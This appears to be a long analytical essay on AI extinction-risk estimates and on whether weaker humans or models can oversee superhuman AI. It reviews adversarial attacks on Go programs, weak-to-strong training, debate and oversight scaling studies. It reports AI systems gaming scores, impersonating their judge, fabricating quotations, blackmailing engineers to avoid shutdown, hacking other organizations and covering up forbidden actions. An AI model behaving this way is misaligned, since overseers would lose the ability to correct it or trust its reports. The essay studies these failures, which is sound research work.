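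Chappell is right about expected value, and Thorstad is right that expected value can't establish the probability. A worrier who says "even 1% would be enough" has to give some reason for the 1%, and a skeptic who says "one in a billion" has to give a reason that leaves almost no room for error. Chappell cites a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and colleagues on this problem. Suppose a skeptic argues that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the risk is 10% if it does. The overall risk is then at least 0.1%, a million times higher than the skeptic's figure. Thorstad could ask where the 10% comes from, but replacing it with 0.1% still leaves an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the skeptic's figure.

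### Past technologies and other comparisons

A skeptic can try to justify the low prior by citing the track record of past technologies. Hanania says it is hard to think of many voluntarily used technologies that didn't make the world better in the long run. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial if it doesn't destroy us, and he worries that frightened politicians will delay it, as he thinks they did nuclear power.

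Exceptions include asbestos and leaded gasoline, which people used for decades before governments restricted them. These cases support Hanania's argument more than they weaken it, because people noticed the harm and mostly stopped. The record is good evidence that a new technology will usually be worth having. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a technology that is beneficial on average can still carry a small chance of killing everyone.

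The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens on the next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Scott Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions, which makes the chance for the next one about 1%. With a thousand inventions, it would be about 0.1%. The rule assumes that the next invention resembles the earlier ones, but superhuman AI might make its own plans, which a steam engine could not do. Even if we ignore that difference, the record of past technologies supports a low prior, but not one as low as one in a hundred million.

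Alexander's other comparison, with the human species that more intelligent ones replaced, gives a far higher figure. In *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell recommends not relying on a single group of comparable cases, or reference class. He would divide his confidence among several approaches, including humanity's record of never having wiped itself out, the fate of earlier human species, expert opinion, and the arguments about each particular danger. He considers any probability from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century and leans toward 1%, though he admits the numbers are basically made up.

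Dividing one's confidence between comparisons makes a near-zero estimate hard to reach. Suppose a skeptic gives 90% of the weight to past technologies, at a risk of 1%, and 10% to the replacement of earlier human species, at a risk of 90%. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%, or 9.9%, and nearly all of that comes from the comparison the skeptic finds less convincing. To stay below 1%, they would have to give that comparison a weight of at most about 1%, even if they put the risk from an ordinary technology at zero. They may have good reasons to do this, since developers train AI and can test it, while earlier species didn't design the people who replaced them. But these are reasons about AI, and the skeptic has to argue for them. Someone worried about AI also can't keep inventing reference classes until the average is high, because that would be Thorstad's naming game again.

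*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* shows how much such adjustments can matter. Its author gave probabilities to eleven claims about AI and calculated a risk of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high, so the author allowed for biases and other factors the calculation had left out, which reduced the estimate to 3.38%, about an eleventh of the original. A year later the estimate was 17.42%, about five times as high, so giving it to two decimal places seems too precise.

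### Does ignorance mean 50%?

If no reference class fits, some people on internet forums use the 50% that Alexander recommended for complete ignorance. This looks like a numerical version of the symmetry objection, and skeptics would have to argue for a lower probability.

Ignorance does sometimes justify a probability of 50%. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a post about a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Almost nobody has evidence about this, but even and odd numbers alternate, so there is no reason to favor either. Elga's other example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. The next object either will or won't be toothpaste, but that doesn't make the chance 50%, because the two possibilities aren't symmetric the way even and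 odd are.

Superhuman AI is more like the bag. If the possible outcomes are "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", equal probabilities give extinction a 50% chance. If they are "nobody builds it", "people control it", "it escapes but some people survive" and "it escapes and everyone dies", equal probabilities give extinction a 25% chance. We can also reach the same four outcomes by asking whether anyone builds it, then whether it escapes, then whether everyone dies. If each answer has a 50% chance, extinction has a 12.5% chance. And if every number of survivors from zero to eight billion is equally likely, the chance of extinction is about one in eight billion.

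The first and last of these answers are based on the same information about AI, so a skeptic can reject 50% as a starting point but can't replace it with one in eight billion.

Some philosophers think that in cases like the bag a person shouldn't have a single probability, only a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga disagrees. A skeptic who says they have no idea could use a range to avoid defending a figure like 17.42%. But a skeptic who says the probability is near zero would need as much evidence for a range that narrow as for a single low number.

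## Hinton's question: when has the less intelligent controlled the more intelligent?

Geoffrey Hinton thinks superhuman AI is better compared with cases in which something less intelligent has controlled something more intelligent than with past inventions. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about AI. On May 2 he told CNN that there are "very few examples" of such control, according to a report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. He expected a much smarter AI to have learned manipulation from people and to program its way around any restrictions.

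By December 2024 Hinton could name only one example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, a baby and its mother. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* recounts that on a 2026 podcast he asked the host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many cases he knew of, and Kantrowitz answered "Zero". Hinton made the point most recently in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He said there are not many examples in nature and compared people overseeing a superhuman AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", adding that the gap in intelligence could be much greater than that (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

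Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He is right about the bus, but the comparison assumes the 10% that Huang disputes. The lack of examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent might give Huang a reason to accept it.

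How much the scarcity of examples matters depends on how many chances there have been for one to appear. Most pairs in nature with a very large gap in intelligence consist of humans and some other animal. Because humans are the more intelligent side each time, these pairs are closer to one case than to thousands. The other animals also didn't design us or choose what we would want. Nobody has an example of a species building something far more intelligent than itself and then either keeping or losing control of it. The closest case is parents whose children grow up more intelligent than they are. These parents do lose control, usually without disaster, but the gap is small. So the symmetry objection also applies to Hinton's question if he means it as proof that control will fail.

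David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, objects that Hinton never defines "more intelligent". In an interview with Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, he compares this to calling a car a faster runner than a person, even though a flight of stairs will stop a Formula One car. The analogy fit the chatbots of 2023, but superhuman AI would have few such limitations. Krakauer wants to argue from the precedents of dangerous tools, such as firearms and nuclear weapons. He accepted that autonomy would be new, but thought AI was so far about as dangerous as junk mail. By August 2026, according to Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organizations' systems, so tools are no longer obviously a better comparison than Hinton's.

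Hinton says "few" rather than "none", so a single counterexample doesn't refute him. It can still be useful if we can tell what made the control work and whether the same thing would work on an AI.

### A mother, a virus and a fungus

A mother is far more intelligent than her baby, but the baby doesn't control her. She decides when it goes to bed, and she takes it for vaccinations it would refuse. The baby is safe because she cares about it, and evolution favored parents who cared about their babies.

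Hinton wants developers to copy this by giving AI something like maternal instincts. Fortune (2025) reported that he made the proposal in August 2025, when he also predicted that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and get more control. TechCentral.ie's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as wanting AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". In his one example, then, the less intelligent party is safe without being in control. If his proposal worked, people could be safe from an AI they couldn't stop, so a proof that nobody can control superhuman AI would not show that it must end in catastrophe.

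Nobody yet knows how to give an AI such care reliably. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* also objects that an AI would work out for itself that it needs to survive, whereas caring about people would only be a preference from its training, so survival would win whenever the two conflicted. This seems to get the order wrong, because in Hinton's own account an AI wants to survive in order to achieve its goals. An AI whose main goal was our welfare would have no reason to protect itself at our expense, just as some parents die to save their children.

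Two readers answered Hinton in letters to the Guardian, published as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Withers argues that things with no intelligence, such as coronaviruses, regulate human behavior all the time. A virus did keep billions of people at home, but it could not direct them to do anything in particular, and people developed vaccines against it.

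A fungus called *Ophiocordyceps* comes closer to real control. It infects carpenter ants, makes them climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto a leaf, then kills them and spreads its spores from the body. The fungus has no brain, but it doesn't need to outthink the ant because it works on the ant's body from the inside.

Developers have even better access to their AI systems than the fungus has to its ants. They can copy a model, pause it, and change any of the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. The fungus is the most encouraging of the natural examples because it controls ants without having to outthink them. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people won't keep control by "just outthinking" AI, but that they might still manage to make it benevolent "because we're still in control". But the fungus had millions of years of evolution to find the chemicals that work on its ants,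 and developers mostly don't know which numbers to change to rule out dangerous behavior. They would also lose access to an AI that had copied itself onto computers they couldn't reach.

### Staff, scholars and enslaved people

Yann LeCun thinks offices already answer Hinton's question, because bosses there manage people smarter than themselves. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said of superintelligent AI that "we're going to be their boss" (Shibu, 2025, *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*). He looks forward to having a staff of superintelligent assistants and says he likes working with people smarter than he is.

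Many managers direct people who know far more than they do, but the gap in intelligence is narrow. A hospital director who can't operate on a heart can still follow a surgeon's explanation, ask a second surgeon, and notice when too many patients die. The surgeon probably wants his patients to live, and he also needs a salary and a license, can only be in one place at a time, and would go to prison for a serious crime.

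Most of these checks would be weak against a superhuman AI. A salary would matter to it only if money served its goals, and prison would mean little to a program that can run in many places at once. The second opinion is more promising, since people could have one AI check another. Researchers have begun to test how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones. But a second opinion works only if the AIs don't cooperate against the people relying on them, and OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another when they attacked Hugging Face.

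Rulers have controlled experts who knew far more than they did about some subject. In 1937 Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, who then designed a bomber as a prisoner, working with other captive engineers. Stalin could not have designed it, but he was much better at politics than Tupolev, and he had the guards. A superhuman AI would be better than its rulers at politics as well as engineering, so it would be more like the mayors of the palace, the officials to whom the Frankish kings left the work of government. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed his king and took the throne.

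Burt's examples are slavery and political oppression, which he thinks succeed regardless of which side is more intelligent. There was no gap in intelligence between slaveholders as a group and the people they enslaved, though many enslaved people must have been cleverer than their owners. Slaveholders relied on weapons and courts, and they tried to keep enslaved people ignorant. Several American states made it a crime to teach them to read.

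This is the strongest counterexample from human history. It shows that a group that starts out with the weapons and the laws can control equally capable people for centuries. Humans start out in that position with AI, since they own the data centers and command the armies. But instead of keeping AI ignorant, developers train it on a large share of everything people have written, and businesses connect it to their email and code. Burt acknowledges the problem at the end of his letter, where he says that if we deliberately hand over our affairs to these machines, we deserve everything we get. Control also sometimes failed even against equals. In Haiti, enslaved people rebelled in 1791 and had founded their own state by 1804.

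LeCun also argued, in a post on X, that even among humans the smartest don't dominate the others and aren't the ones who most want to. This is plausible, but people differ from each other in intelligence much less than they would from a superhuman AI. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players will win, because they are all tall, but it would be a good guide if they played against young children.

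He also pointed to orangutans, which are smart but, in his view, have no drive to dominate because they are not a social species. But an AI without that drive could still endanger us. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people who had no wish to dominate them cleared their forests for timber and palm oil, and the orangutans couldn't stop them.

LeCun's prediction that we will be the boss therefore depends on his other prediction, that engineers will build superhuman AI with no aim except to do the tasks people give it. If they succeed, the office is a good comparison, but we can't learn from today's offices whether they will.

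### What economists know about better-informed agents

Economists have studied for decades what happens when people hire someone who knows more than they do. Economists call the employer the principal and the person hired the agent. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often earn more than the work requires. This extra is called an agency rent.

Suppose a project brings its owner $400 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 80% if the agent works hard and 50% if he doesn't, and working hard is as unpleasant to him as losing $30. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds, and she can't fine the agent if it fails, so she offers a bonus for success. Hard work raises the agent's chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $100 to make the effort worthwhile (0.3 × $100 = $30). The agent then earns $80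 on average for work he would have done for $30, so his rent is $50. The owner keeps $320 − $80 = $240 on average, which is better than the $200 she could expect if the agent didn't work hard.

Making this agent smarter would change nothing, because the calculation already assumes that he reasons perfectly. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets or seek influence for themselves. Hanson says economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden information, noisy results, and agents who can easily coordinate, but have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are still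 modest. He concludes that the burden of argument should lie on anyone who says AI will be radically different.

This is a better reason for an unequal burden than most, because a large body of research supports it. But the losses are modest partly because of the assumptions. The owner in the example knows every option the agent has, and a court will enforce their contract. Suppose the agent had a third option that would cost the owner $100,000 and ruin her. If there were even a 1% chance that he would take it, she would lose $1,000 on average, more than the project could ever earn her. She needs to know whether he has such an option, but she can't learn that from the model, because someone has to list his options before doing the calculation.

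All else is also unlikely to be equal, because a much smarter agent would know more that the principal doesn't, a difficulty Hanson himself lists. Economists have also rarely modeled a principal who reasons less well than the agent, since they more often worry about clever firms exploiting ordinary people. A comment under Hanson's post dismisses objections like these as generic excuses, because no field can explore every combination of assumptions. That would be a good answer if the missing combination were obscure, but it is the one people are arguing about.

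Hanson asks his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones. Sometimes the child does well. Henry III of England was nine when he inherited a kingdom in civil war in 1216. William Marshal, a formidable soldier, won the war for him and never tried to take the crown. Edward V was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle and protector, Richard, took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Both protectors were very capable, so a child choosing between them would have needed to know what they wanted.

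The ordinary version of the problem already exists in AI. According to an abstract posted under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites newer evidence that AI agents acquire goals of their own and are willing to deceive people. It argues that economists already have the concepts for studying such behavior, including cases where an agent delays its subversion. Economics, Hanson's field, may therefore help people design better checks, but it hasn't shown that they would hold against a superhuman agent.

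### Chess and Go

Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since 1997 and Go programs since 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's most famous move went against centuries of conventional wisdom and changed how people play. These programs are the only superhuman systems with a long record, and nobody has lost control of one.

A chess program can be far better than any person, but only at one game. It can only choose legal moves, and it has no information about the person who might close it. Everyone in this dispute, however worried, would have predicted that people could control such a program, so the fact that they can doesn't show who is right about general systems.

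It does give some evidence about reliability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how the copy would respond to any position but could not inspect its internal workings.

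When KataGo played without looking ahead, it passed too early against the first attacker, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games, although its training took only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing early, the attacker lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They then trained another attacker against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human player. KataGo did better when it searched further, but it still lost 72% of games when it searched so much that a single move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

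The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone.

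KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new attackers beat all of them. The first defense was a set of later KataGo versions that had seen many more examples of the attack. The second was a version trained over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, in case KataGo's older design was to blame.

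| Go program | Search per move (visits) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more examples | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more examples still | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
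| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

A visit is one step of the program's search through possible continuations, and about 64 per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman. The rows are not all comparable, because the programs used different numbers of visits. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so the defenses did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any particular attack took little compute, but they couldn't stop new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which people can easily learn to defend against.

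Since then, KataGo has added stronger networks, in March and April 2026, and later one based on transformers, according to AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games. The transformer network plays better, but the transformer tested in the experiments had the same weakness as the older design, so the change alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone. Even the chess program Stockfish had a rare error involving repeated positions and pinned pieces, which was fixed in version 18, according to its release notes.

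KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to study their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they trained a program to look for it. A system can therefore perform very well for years and still fail badly in a situation that nobody has thought to try. Good behavior in ordinary use is not enough to show that a superhuman AI will always behave well. Tseng and colleagues expect reliability to be even harder to achieve outside Go, in settings with less clear rules and many more ways to attack.

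A skeptic can draw a more hopeful lesson from these experiments, because they are an answer to Hinton's question. A program that loses to amateurs repeatedly beat one that no human can match in normal play. It won because it could practice against a frozen copy of KataGo any number of times, while KataGo learned nothing between games. Developers have the same advantage over an AI they haven't released, since they can copy it, run it millions of times, and search for situations where it fails.

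But it was always clear whether the attacker had won, because the rules of Go determine the winner. Developers who ask a superhuman AI for an economic policy or a new drug may not be able to tell whether they got a good one. A more general system might also learn to recognize tests and behave differently during them, which KataGo couldn't do.

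## Experiments with weak supervisors and stronger AI models

Somebody has to judge whether a language model has given good advice or written safe code, because no set of rules determines it. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell which answers are good, and they often couldn't if an AI became much more capable than its supervisors.

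Researchers use weak supervisors, either small models or people who know little about the subject, to train or judge more capable models. Nobody can test directly whether people can control a superhuman AI without having one, so these experiments are the closest available evidence.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, sometimes incorrectly. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do without labeling errors.

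The large model could simply have copied the small one's mistakes. But it had already learned a lot about these tasks from reading huge amounts of text, so Burns and colleagues hoped the labels would only have to show it which task to do. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The student is the large model trained by the weak supervisor, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained by a perfect supervisor. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered half of the 30-point gap, while one that only copies its supervisor stays at 60% and recovers none of it.

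The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student, by encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers |
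| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the lesson up in small steps |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the same conversations |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, an encouraging sign that people could train a superhuman AI. But the results were worst for predicting people's preferences. That task is the most like real training because developers use such predictions to decide which answers to reward. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

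By 2026, AI systems were doing this research themselves. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

The models in this experiment were tiny by 2026 standards, and some of the 97% may come from the agents tuning their methods to that particular test, since they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems, while another worked on math but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they drew out the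 model's own preferences badly, and that a better attempt might succeed.

The agents also cheated. On math problems they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and on coding problems they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both tricks let them do well without the weak teacher, although the experiment was supposed to measure how useful that teacher was. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which label was correct. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this.

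### Judges who hear two sides

A weak supervisor may do better with help. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The judge may not be able to spot a subtle mistake alone, but the opposing model is equally capable and has an incentive to point it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Even after a debate, participants were wrong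 in more than 40% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. A weighted vote among several people was right in 65.3% of cases.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Debate can work only if the truth has some advantage in an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) looked for this advantage in conversations between people and a single AI. When people were unsure of the answer, the AI persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. It had more trouble persuading them of falsehoods only when they were already confident in the truth. People supervising a superhuman AI would often be unsure of the answer.

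Older debate experiments gave the judge a simpler handicap. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen. Debate helped weaker judges in this setting, and more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by supplying missing information. People supervising a superhuman AI might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

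Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore showed the judge everything. One model proposed an answer to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them.

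The gap in ability does not explain why debate failed in some pairings, because it succeeded in one where the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%. This is some of the best evidence for optimism, because it shows that a judge can use criticism of answers it could rarely have found itself. But these puzzles have definite solutions, so a judge that checks the critic's points can often verify them.

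Very weak judges may need a less adversarial format than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AIs worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, though stronger judges did slightly worse. But a supervisor who trusts the AIs' agreement has no protection if they agree on something false.

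### Training against a judge

In all these debates, the models argued without learning from the verdicts. A model trained on the verdicts for long enough may learn to fool the judge. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports on such training at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging instead of a person. A solver wrote answers to difficult math problems, and a fixed, weaker judge decided whether each answer was correct. The solver learned to insert comments pretending to come from the judge, and it was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its scores kept rising while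 the answers got worse.

The researchers then added a critic, the same model in a second role, and rewarded it whenever the judge rejected the solver's answer. The solver stopped impersonating the judge, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer declined. At its best, the solver got 72.6% of problems right without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training on the correct answers instead produced 77.3%, so the critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%.

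That 45% is measured from the solver's score without the critic, whereas Burns and colleagues measure from the supervisor's own score. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so by their definition training without the critic recovered about 56% of the gap and training with it about 76%. Both methods are reasonable, but the difference makes it risky to compare percentages from different papers.

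In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a word limit, but they think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solver, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver respond made up for much of the judge's weakness.

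### How success falls as the gap grows

Max Tegmark, who asked for evidence of safety in the Munk debate, co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much a gap in ability matters. Models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. In the debate game, the overseer judges two debaters. In the coding game, it looks for a harmful function that the opponent has hidden in a program. In the fourth, a role-playing game, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

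They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a rating for general ability and a separate rating for each role in each game, so the researchers could see how much an increase in general ability helped each side.

They then used these ratings to estimate how well people could supervise AI in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every stage has to succeed. If the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the estimated chances of success are:

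| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an escape | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for larger gaps.

Smaller steps make each stage easier but add more stages that can fail. Suppose the rules favor the overseer so much that it beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for either side. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer would win half the time. One intermediate model would create two stages, each with a 76% chance of success, for an overall chance of 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. Three intermediate models would create four stages, each with an 85% chance of success, but the overall chance would fall to about 52%. In this example, two stages work best.

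The games are simple, and these percentages are not forecasts of what a real company would face. A person could easily spot many of the hidden functions, and another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. The debate figure assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Skeptics can find some encouragement in the debate and escape games, where more capable overseers did better but more capable opponents did not. The code game was less encouraging because opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, though mainly by writing hidden functions that worked rather than ones that were harder to find. Even so, a success rate of 51.7% is very low for a safety measure. Engels and colleagues note that American rules require the annual chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core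 to be below one in 10,000.

### Whether good behavior carries over

A supervisor can check a model's behavior in only some of the situations it will meet. Even if every answer in training is good, the model must still behave well in situations that training didn't cover.

Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to prevent this in older Claude models. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved scores on the fictional dilemmas but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing its misbehavior in the fictional ones to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave admirably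 also helped.

This is good evidence that training can carry over, since giving ethical advice is quite different from facing a threat of shutdown. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports similar success with ten known problems, including deception and flattery. AI agents designed training that reduced each problem, and the improvement also appeared on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

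But models trained on identical examples can still behave differently in other situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different principles they were supposed to follow, then trained both on the same examples of good behavior. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use such documents to influence what a model learns from its examples, but a supervisor who sees only the examples can't tell which values the model has learned.

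Anthropic's own researchers were still dissatisfied with alignment training at the end of 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the successes, which show that good behavior can carry over to new contexts but not that it reliably does. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading that reasoning may miss more.

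### The optimists' reading of present models

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think current models give good reason to expect safety. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents or governments have over people, because training can directly adjust every number in the network. They also expect AI to learn human values before it becomes dangerous, because moral judgments are simple and appear throughout the text it learns from.

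Their argument about training partly addresses the worry that developers don't know which numbers to change, because training finds the changes automatically. But the changes it finds are ones that raise the score, and the score depends on the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the researchers could adjust every number in the solver, and the adjustments made during training taught it to impersonate the judge.

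The argument about values has some support from Burns and colleagues, who found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though the researchers trained them to match its labels. The larger students seemed to rely more on what they already knew, as we would expect if a model already understands what people want and training only has to draw it out. But students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which answers people prefer, the task where this understanding should have helped most. The objection to Mitchell's argument in the Munk debate also applies here, since a model can understand our values without acting on them.

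When people keep buying an AI system, that is also evidence that it is safe, but only for tasks they can judge. As the answers from Kenton and colleagues' solver got worse, a customer who couldn't check the math would have become more satisfied with them.

People who worry about future AI often agree that present models behave fairly well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most of them "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The record has become more mixed since then. Besides the hacking incidents, Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up forbidden actions.

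Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the good behavior of present models should reassure us. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that superhuman AI will be dangerous, and thinks present models had a 90% chance of behaving well if it will be safe and a 60% chance if it will be dangerous. Seeing the good behavior should lower their probability of danger to about 14%. If they expect trouble only from more capable systems, and so replace the 60% with 85%, it should fall only to about 19%. Belrose and Pope are right that present models are evidence, but moving from 20% to their estimate of 1% on this evidence alone would require good behavior to be about 25 times as likely if superhuman AI will be safe as if it will be dangerous.

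### What extrapolation assumes

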